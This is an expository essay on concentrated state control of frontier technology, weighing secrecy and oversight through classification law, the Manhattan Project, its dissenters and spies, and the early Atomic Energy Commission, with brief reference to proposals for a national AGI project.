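# Concentrated state control of frontier technology: secret programmes, their risks and their oversight

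## What concentrated control is and why it may be a risk

A technology is under concentrated control when one state, or one agency within it, holds most of the capability and decides who may use it and who may know about it. Governments have mostly tried this with frontier technologies, meaning leading-edge technologies whose full powers and dangers nobody yet knows. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union later hid a large biological weapons programme. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, long held most of the country's expertise in codes. Some people now want a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), which could go as far as a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people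 at most intellectual work.

There are serious arguments that putting a dangerous technology in so few hands makes disaster more likely, and others that it makes disaster less likely. The two sides often mean different things by "control", which covers several things that a state can hold separately.

### Building, using and knowing

A state can concentrate the ability to build a technology, the right to use it, or the knowledge of what it is and does. An army that can't build its own software may buy it from a private company and still have sole control over how soldiers use it. An intelligence agency may be the only organisation that knows about a flaw it has discovered in a cipher anyone can buy.

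The number of people who work on a secret programme is a poor guide to how many know its purpose. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of whom did not know what they were making. A machinist can work from a drawing and a tolerance, and a clerk from a purchase order, without knowing what the work is for. If managers divide the work finely enough, only the few people who fit the pieces together will see its purpose. So if someone defends a secret programme by pointing out that thousands of people worked on it, it matters how many of them could have explained what it was for, and how many of those were free to object.

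### How concentration is argued to cause harm

The simplest worry is about mistakes. The people who made a mistake are badly placed to see it, and open science gets round this by letting strangers with no stake in the answer attack it. A closed programme has only its own staff, whose careers may depend on its budget. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that classifying technical information slowed its flow inside the government's own system and could easily do more harm than good by stifling criticism. (The argument is weaker where hardly anyone outside has the skill to check the work.)

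Secrecy also lets officials hide failures and illegal acts. Senator John Kerry, whose committee had read thousands of classified documents on missing American servicemen, said in 1993 that he doubted more than a couple of hundred pages still needed protection. He thought classification more often hid bad political news. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a federal commission on secrecy, gave Kerry's remark as one reason Congress had created the commission.

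Another danger is that a government uses the capability against its opponents at home. Equipment that lets an agency read a foreign ambassador's cables works just as well on the opposition leader's messages. If nobody outside the agency knows what the equipment does, outsiders will not notice that the target has changed.

Rival states have to guess what a secret programme can do. Their military planners tend to guess high, because underestimating the programme could lose a war, while overestimating it wastes money. A rival may then start a programme of its own that more openness would have made unnecessary. But openness doesn't always calm a rival, because a state that can see how far behind it is also has reason to hurry.

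Finally, a programme that keeps everything worth stealing in one place makes that place an attractive target. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. Keeping outsiders out gives only limited protection, because the main espionage threat, according to the 1997 commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, comes from trusted insiders who hold clearances and decide to spy later in their careers.

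These risks come from different kinds of concentration, so they call for different remedies. Errors go uncaught and failures stay hidden when too few people know about the programme. Repression at home also requires that only the government can use the technology. Theft is a risk when the work is concentrated at a single site, even if everyone knows the programme exists.

### The case for concentration

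Defenders of concentrated control usually argue first that it limits the spread of dangerous technology. Nobody can take back a published recipe for a weapon, and every extra laboratory that can make something dangerous is another place where it can leak or a member of staff can sell it. Limiting the number of holders won't stop determined rivals for ever, but a delay of several years may help a great deal if people use the time to build defences.

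Good security is also expensive, and much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the project. Somebody has to vet the staff, guard the buildings and protect the networks from foreign intelligence services. A state can pay for this once and do it properly, while ten competing firms might each buy a weaker version. If all ten hold something nearly as valuable, a thief only has to break into the worst guarded. This is a good reply to the worry about a single target, but whether it succeeds depends on how much better protected the single project is and how much more a thief would gain by getting in. Strong security also doesn't require the state to build the technology itself. Lockheed's Skunk Works, which began developing secret spy planes for the United States in the 1950s, was part of a private company and became a model of well-kept secrets.

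Another argument is about whether concentrated control reduces haste. Two developers who each expect the other to release first have a reason to cut their testing short. Putting them under one management removes that domestic pressure, but a foreign competitor remains and may speed up on hearing of the merger. Much of the debate over a single AGI project is about which effect is larger.

Another argument for state control is that if somebody must decide whether to release a dangerous technology, it should be somebody voters can remove, and they can remove a president but not a company's board. I think this is the most attractive part of the case in a democracy, but it depends on voters, or the people they elect, knowing that there was a decision.

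These arguments support keeping production and technical detail in few hands, but they give much less support to hiding a programme's existence, cost or failures from the legislature. Defenders of that secrecy can answer that a rival who learns a programme exists can infer that the technology is possible, which saves the rival years of doubt, and that every legislator who is told about the programme might leak it.

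### Classification, compartments and special access

Classification is the legal system by which a government restricts information to people it has cleared (vetted and approved). In the United States, most of it rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which defines three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The order was still in force when the Information Security Oversight Office published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

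Relatively few people may classify information for the first time: the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and other officials, and those to whom they delegate the power. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations. But anyone who copies or summarises a classified document carries its markings over to the new one, and needs no special authority to do so. Agencies also write classification guides, which tell staff how to mark whole categories of information. These practices multiply the number of classified documents. The 1997 commission cited an estimate of 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995.

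The order limits classification. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment to an agency. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, although the order expressly gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court. Classification normally expires after ten years, or after up to 25 if the official considers the information sensitive enough. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for longer, which reflects the argument about spread.

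To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that a particular task requires that particular information. Managers apply the same idea when they compartmentalise work, dividing it so that each cleared person sees only the part needed for a given task. American intelligence agencies nest these divisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes a scheme in which a top-level "control system" can contain compartments, which can contain sub-compartments.

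A special access programme is a classified programme that restricts access more tightly than its classification level normally requires. Only six senior officials (including the secretaries of defence and energy) or their principal deputies may create one, unless the president authorises someone else. If no statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules won't protect it. The intelligence agencies have an equivalent, the controlled access programme. Some of these are "unacknowledged", meaning that only people with access know they exist.

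### Secrecy as regulation

Moynihan's commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, was only the second inquiry into official secrecy that Congress had set up by statute. The first had reported forty years before. The main idea of Moynihan's commission was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Ordinary regulation governs how citizens must behave, so the government publishes it. Moynihan called secrecy "the ultimate mode" of regulation because it governs what citizens may know, and nobody tells them what they may not know.

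The comparison is useful because Americans already had ways to restrain ordinary regulators. From 1935 the government printed its rules in the Federal Register, and from 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act let citizens question a rule and challenge it in court. Secrecy had no similar restraints. Apart from nuclear information, which fell under the Atomic Energy Act, a federal secret was whatever "anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", the commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. This can happen without any bad intent, since secrecy, in the view Moynihan took from the sociologist Max Weber, is a normal way for bureaucracies to do business.

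The commission thought that excessive secrecy left both policymakers and the public uninformed. Moynihan's example was the Bay of Pigs, the invasion of Cuba that the United States planned in secret and carried out in April 1961, hoping to set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. In the spring of 1960 a social scientist, Lloyd Free, had organised a survey that asked a thousand Cubans to rate their well-being five years earlier, at that time and five years ahead. They were very hopeful about the future and mostly dreaded the return of the previous dictator. Free concluded that they were unlikely to desert Castro. His results were public, and American agencies received them, while the Cuban embassy sent for ten copies. The revolt never came, and Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if someone had classified it.

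I don't think this shows quite as much as Moynihan wanted it to. The government had the survey and took no notice of it, so secrecy had not blocked access to it. The story fits a narrower claim, that people who work with secrets come to discount information that isn't secret. It is also a single case, which he picked with hindsight. Still, a wider circle of planners might have included someone who had read Free's survey.

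The commission had no wish to abolish secrecy, some of which it considered vital for saving lives and for diplomacy. It argued that officials would guard the important secrets better if they had fewer to guard. It proposed a law under which:

- officials could classify information only where they could demonstrate a need, and would have to weigh the benefit of disclosure against it;
- secrets would lapse after ten years unless the agency recertified them, and after thirty unless release would do demonstrable harm to a person or to ongoing government activities;
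- nobody could treat the law as authority to withhold information from Congress.

The commission's congressional members introduced the Government Secrecy Act in Congress, but it never became law. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes the bill's background. Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, but overclassification persisted. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, were still concentrating on the problem in 2025, according to the Board's *Annual Report to Congress*.

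The comparison to regulation is imperfect because a government can publish a speed limit without weakening it, but a full public list of its secrets would give many of them away. Someone with access must therefore do the checking on the public's behalf.

### Overseers and their distance from decisions

An oversight body is an institution that checks an agency from outside its chain of command. Legislative committees can question officials and withhold funding. Courts can halt an unlawful programme, but generally only if someone brings a case, and people don't sue over programmes they don't know about. Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from within, with some independence from its managers. Technical regulators employ their own scientists and engineers, who can test a machine instead of relying on the maker's claims.

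Any of these can exist on paper and still have little influence over the decisions that matter. It may lack clearance, technical staff, timely notice or the power to act, and fixing one of these gaps does not fix the others.

Clearance is the most obvious obstacle to oversight. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies classify information. But for a special access programme, the head of the agency may limit access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive. It is hard to see how one person could audit a large weapons programme.

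A shortage of technical staff is easier to overlook, because an overseer is still present. A legislator who is briefed on a new reactor or cipher without an expert's help can ask only fairly general questions and has to take the answers on trust. The number of staff matters too. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office carried out only five on-site inspections and reviewed nine classification guides, eight of which it found deficient in some respect. The guides came from three bodies, so they are a weak basis for generalising, but they give little reason to think that further reviews would find few problems.

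Under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Defense Department may not start a special access programme until 30 days after the defence committees of Congress have received notice. But the secretary of defence may leave particular details out of reports to those committees if including them would harm national security, and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each. Based on the committees and subcommittees listed in the law, that is at most twelve people. The duty to send regular annual reports ended on the last day of 2021, according to an editorial note to the law.

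Congress has instead tightened its oversight of intelligence programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2022 act requires agencies to notify Congress before they create a controlled access programme, report on their programmes every year and give briefings at least twice a year. Presidents may still limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to the Gang of Eight, the eight leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees.

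Overseers who have clearance, staff and notice of a programme may still be unable to stop anything. For instance, a panel of officials from several departments hears appeals against classification decisions, but an agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. Members of Congress can vote against a budget, but if their concerns come from a classified briefing, they can't explain their vote to the public or to most of their colleagues.

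## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of concentrated control that did what its founders wanted, and people who want a single national project to build AGI often call their proposal a "Manhattan Project for AI". At the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to move from studies to full development. The Army exploded a bomb in July 1945. The project was also a model for later secret programmes. Compartmentation, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress all began or matured in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

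### A small circle and a great many workers

In October 1941 Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for himself and a handful of advisers, the Top Policy Group. The government published its account of the project, the physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a few days after Hiroshima. It lists the advisers as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant. The group had no member from Congress or the State Department. Britain had more say than either, because in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945.

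General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the project in September 1942. In his memoirs he called compartmentation the heart of security, and he applied it strictly. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, he remembered being told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!"

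Strict compartmentation could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in New Mexico, later recalled that a visiting colleague found Oak Ridge staff moving uranium in watery solution, unaware that it might start a chain reaction. Officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and makes a far smaller quantity dangerous. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain, and the plant changed its storage. This is one man's recollection, shaped by years of retelling, but compartmentation would be expected to produce this kind of error. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole problem together, since they could hardly solve it otherwise.

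Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013). The report also shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates 485,000 hires up to August 1945, far more than peak employment because workers left so quickly. Monthly accounts in the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, which a reader copied out beneath his article, put total spending at about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

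### Paying for it

Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the funding request before an appropriations committee. He proposed that Congress instead vote a sum for the president to spend at his discretion. Wellerstein (2011) relates in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* that Bush worried in other letters that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Bush estimated the total cost at $400 million, about a fifth of what the government eventually spent.

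The Army funded the project from its ordinary appropriations. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Stimson that the money came from the Corps of Engineers' budget and from a general heading called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee that an important secret project accounted for the large sums, but did not say what the project was.

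In 1944 Stimson and Bush told a few congressional leaders more about the project. By the usual count, they briefed three from the House in February and four senators in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a reporter who investigated the episode, puts the total at eight. Either figure is under 2 per cent of the 531 members of Congress, in the year when the project employed the most people. By the end of January 1944, before these briefings, the Army had spent about $430 million, more than Bush's estimate for the entire project.

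The rest of Congress heard rumours from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the subcommittee for military appropriations, wanted to inspect a site in early 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several further questions, and none of its members objected.

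On 24 February 1945 Congressman Engel told Patterson and Groves that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and the country's most capable industrial companies stood behind it. He also rebuked Engel for dictating a letter on the subject to a stenographer. Two friendlier congressmen suggested letting Engel see a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and the like. Patterson recommended this compromise to Stimson, expecting it to satisfy Engel "for the time being".

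Because of the secrecy, Congress could check whether the Army had overpaid for a road, but not whether the project was worth its cost. This was a real loss of control, since budget committees exist to catch problems like the project's fivefold overrun. But a well-informed committee might have cancelled the project in 1943, when no one had yet shown that a bomb would work. Whether that counts for or against the secrecy depends on whether one thinks the executive had the right to take that risk alone.

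### Truman in 1943 and 1945

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production. In June 1943 its staff began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was about to build the Hanford plutonium works. Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. Truman asked for no explanation, but he picked up some idea of what the plant was for and passed it on to a correspondent, which gives some support to Roosevelt's fear of congressional leaks. When Truman tried again in March 1944 to get one of his investigators into the project, Stimson refused and in his diary called Truman a nuisance.

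Truman became vice president in January 1945, but still nobody briefed him. His predecessor, Wallace, had belonged to the Top Policy Group, but Roosevelt had chosen him personally, not as vice president, so Truman did not inherit the seat. Stimson mentioned a new explosive to Truman on the evening of Roosevelt's death, 12 April, but did not brief him fully until 25 April. Groves joined that briefing and brought a paper he had finished two days earlier. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and should be "a decisive factor" in winning the war sooner.

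Truman had 103 days between that briefing and the bombing of Hiroshima. According to OSTI's account of early plans for international control, he did not know of the secret understanding about the bomb that Roosevelt and Churchill had signed at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. The American copy had been filed among naval papers, apparently because its title used the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys", and a clerk thought it concerned ships.

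### How far the dissenters got

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied work. He soon concluded that the bomb would lead to an arms race unless the United States and Britain told the Soviet Union about it before using it. He knew that the Russians were already aware of the project and expected them to do all they could to catch up, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces an official history. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt received him kindly in August, but at Hyde Park the two leaders rejected openness and agreed in writing to have Bohr's activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

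The two men who could act on Bohr's advice both heard his argument and disagreed with it, so poor access does not explain his failure. He was not alone, since Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson that same September about the need to release some information after the war. Telling Stalin about the bomb might have earned some trust while revealing little, as he had spies inside the project. It might also have changed nothing, because Stalin had strong reasons to want his own bomb even if his allies told him about theirs.

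In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise Truman on atomic policy, with a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that on 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against a Japanese target of military significance, as soon as possible and without warning. Members had discussed a harmless demonstration, but mostly over lunch the day before.

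Compton, who oversaw the project's laboratory in Chicago, told scientists there about the committee's work, and several of them objected. On 11 June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), formally the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, set out the case against a surprise attack. Its summary argued that the bomb could not remain an American "secret weapon" for more than a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the underlying physics. The report warned that an arms race would follow unless states agreed on international control, and that a country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to win other countries' trust. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island.

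James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Stimson. Compton attached a note pointing out that the report left out the lives a quick end to the war might save. The Scientific Panel considered the question of a demonstration and answered on 16 June that it could propose none likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice. Franck's argument therefore got a technical hearing, but from a panel that lacked the military information it needed. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer testified in 1954. He and his colleagues could not tell whether the alternative to using the bomb was really an invasion.

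Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had signed Franck's report, then tried to reach the president directly. In 1939 he had urged other physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret from Germany, but secrecy now hindered his own appeal. His petition of 17 July, with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing detailed terms, and to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it up the Army's chain of command, as the rules required, and it reached Groves on 25 July, the date of the order to drop the bombs. Groves held it until 1 August, when he passed it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it.

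Szilard's petition was the only one of these efforts that officials stopped simply by not delivering it. It also came too late, and it was less radical than people often remember, since it accepted that using the bomb might be justified. Chicago scientists were divided in any case. When the laboratory polled 150 of them that July, 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring about a prompt surrender. The largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, but "military demonstration" could mean nearly anything from an explosion offshore to the bombing of Hiroshima.

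### Burning the atmosphere

The project's own scientists looked for the worst thing that could go wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere across the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one horrified reaction, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than run such a risk. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the atmosphere could not ignite this way, and the project went on.

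Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the full argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy away very quickly, and the air is too transparent to trap it. The physicists compared the two rates and chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they lacked data, for example that nitrogen nuclei reacted about as readily as their size allowed. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. A fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fuel at perfect efficiency to heat enough air to such a temperature, whereas the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

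This careful work shows that a closed programme can criticise itself when capable staff are free to raise alarming ideas. But LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the bombings, although some accounts place it before the first test. The earlier calculations had satisfied the project's leaders without any outside review, even though everyone on earth had a stake in the answer and the people who checked it were colleagues of those building the bomb. Even in 1946, the three physicists called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin.

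On 16 July 1945 the Army exploded an atomic bomb on a steel tower in New Mexico. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the test was "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations". No other country's wartime effort succeeded, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Germany, whose suspected progress had justified the haste and secrecy, had made very little.

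### What Moscow knew

The project's security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks but missed the two most important ones. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came over with the British team in late 1943 and reached Los Alamos the next August. He passed notes on the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier in February 1945, the same month that Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Congressman Albert Engel he could not explain the project. In June Fuchs handed over a much fuller description. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist who was 18 when he joined Los Alamos, approached Soviet agents in October 1944. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

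Stalin's intelligence service knew about the bomb well before Truman did, and in far more detail than any member of Congress. When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little interest.

Defenders of Groves can fairly point out that Fuchs and Hall worked in the one laboratory where Oppenheimer had relaxed compartmentation, and that spies elsewhere in the project gave away much less. Stricter rules at Los Alamos would have limited the damage, but they might well have delayed the bomb. Fuchs spied even though several hundred legislators were kept ignorant of the project, and telling them would not have stopped him. Hall's motive also weakens the defence. He said in the 1990s that he had thought an American monopoly of the bomb dangerous, so the concentration of the weapon in one country was itself a reason for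 him to spy.

### Would wider knowledge have changed the decision?

Many historians doubt that wider oversight would have changed the decision to use the bomb. Groves described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Barton Bernstein, who studied the documents for decades, concluded that Truman and his advisers inherited the assumption that they would use the bomb and saw no reason to look for a way to avoid it. Most legislators would probably have shared that assumption. In a Gallup poll taken days after the bombings, 85 per cent of Americans approved of them, though the end of the war must have raised support. The response to Germany's surrender in May 1945 also supports this doubt, because everyone on the project heard the news and hardly anyone left.

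A demonstration might not have worked either. Japan's six-man war council was still evenly split over terms of surrender on 9 August, after Hiroshima, the Soviet declaration of war and the news of Nagasaki. If the destruction of two cities did not persuade the military leaders, an explosion on an empty island is unlikely to have done so. Historians who think the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to end the war would reply that the real alternative was to wait for that attack. An informed Congress could have debated waiting, but there is no evidence that it would have chosen to.

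The case for wider knowledge of the project is stronger on matters that officials settled by default, such as postwar relations with the Soviet Union. Bohr, Franck, Bush and Conant had all foreseen the problem, but when Truman took office his government had no agreed policy on it, and he had little time to form one.

Historians disagree about whether Truman understood what the first bombs would hit. In his Potsdam diary he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors and not at women and children. Wellerstein argues from this that Truman did not fully grasp that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. Other historians read the entry as self-justification. The order of 25 July let the Army drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from the president. On 10 August, after reports of the damage had arrived and when another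 bomb was about a week from completion, Truman ordered the Army to drop no more without his express authority. He told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another hundred thousand people.

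## The American nuclear monopoly and the Atomic Energy Commission, 1945 to 1974

For four years after Japan surrendered, only the United States had atomic bombs. Congress decided who would control them by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave it nearly all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced this material. The Act barred private companies from owning reactors. Five commissioners took over from Groves's organisation on 1 January 1947. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and flood-control agency.

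The Act also created a new kind of secret called "Restricted Data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material. Such information was secret as soon as it existed, whereas under the ordinary rules an official has to decide that a document is sensitive. This applied even if the person who worked it out had no connection with the government, and the information stayed secret until the AEC released it.

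The Act banned sharing this information with other countries, including Britain. This broke Roosevelt's written promise to Churchill that atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but the legislators who wrote the ban apparently did not know of the promise. R. Gordon Arneson, who became the State Department's adviser on atomic matters, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had found no evidence that Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, knew of it.

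The Act did give the new agency better oversight than the Army had received. A General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the commissioners. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, could write atomic legislation, and the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Early in 1946 a group under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, proposed that an international authority should own the facilities for every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors might struggle to tell whether a national plant served peaceful or military ends, but if no country were allowed to own such a plant, its existence would prove a violation, and other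 countries would have time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, once the controls worked. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and leave enforcement vague. Arneson, who spent two years on the talks, thought no grown man should have taken this proposal seriously. He came to believe that Moscow could never have accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, with or without a veto.

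The American plan looked equally one-sided to the Soviet government. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme at the start, while the United States kept its weapons until a later date that a largely friendly authority would help to set. After handing them over, the Americans would still have known how to make more. The American military also exploded two bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks. Soviet physicists started their first reactor in late December. A few days later, at the end of the month, the United Nations' atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

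A more generous offer would probably have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945 and his spies had given him a design. But the episode shows how hard it is for the holder of a monopoly to bargain it away. If the stronger side promises to disarm later, the weaker side has to trust it when it has most reason not to.

### Why the monopoly gave so little leverage

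Some people wanted to use the bomb, or threaten to, before the monopoly ended. Groves argued early in 1946 that a realistic United States would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's means of making them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control. Arneson remembered "hotheads" in Washington who favoured bombing the Soviet Union at the first opportunity, but he said it was all talk. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of strategy, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

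For the first half of the monopoly, the United States had very little to attack with. On 3 April 1947 the AEC's commissioners briefed Truman at the White House. The number of bombs was so secret that they left it blank in their written report and told him the figure in person. There were parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them assembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. Truman, who had been president for nearly two years, looked shaken. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, noted that at another conference that year he again told Truman the programme had weak spots that would take great energy and much money to repair.

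Hardly anyone else knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Secretary of State George Marshall asked Arneson whether he would recommend bombing Leningrad if war came. Arneson said he would, depending on how many bombs there were. "I never did know how many bombs we had," he told WGBH, and he was unsure whether Marshall knew. The Joint Committee could have demanded the figure, but in its first years it mostly preferred not to have it. Diplomats therefore made plans, and legislators voted money, without knowing the size of the stockpile.

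A good defence of this secrecy is that publishing a figure of seven would have shown Stalin the threat was nearly empty. The government tried to exploit his ignorance during the Berlin crisis by sending B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain without atomic bombs, hoping he would assume they were nuclear-armed. But Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for Moscow, handled atomic business in Washington in 1947 and 1948, and may have passed on enough for Soviet analysts to make a fair estimate.

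Stalin did not act as if the American monopoly put him under great pressure. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the blockade of Berlin lasted almost a year. Even a large stockpile would have been ill-suited to countering a coup or a road closure. The United States also relied on the bomb more than anyone had intended, because the US Army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The monopoly may have kept Stalin from going further, but nobody can show that he wanted to.

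Tests in the spring of 1948 allowed the AEC to make stronger bombs in greater numbers. When Truman was briefed on what this meant for the stockpile, he said it was "enough to wipe out a good part of the world", according to a book extract in CrimeReads that draws on Lilienthal's diary. The United States thus had a sizeable arsenal for only the last year or so of its monopoly, and did not use it. That restraint counts in favour of concentrated control by an elected government, though for most of the period the government had a small arsenal as well as scruples to hold it back.

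### Misjudging the Soviet bomb

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Central Intelligence Agency office responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In October 1946 the office expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

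The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had little high-grade uranium ore, and they estimated the Soviet timetable from the American one. Better evidence came in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal, and the quantity was enough for as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts discounted the calcium because they believed the Russians could not have the ore for so large a programme. In fact, Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

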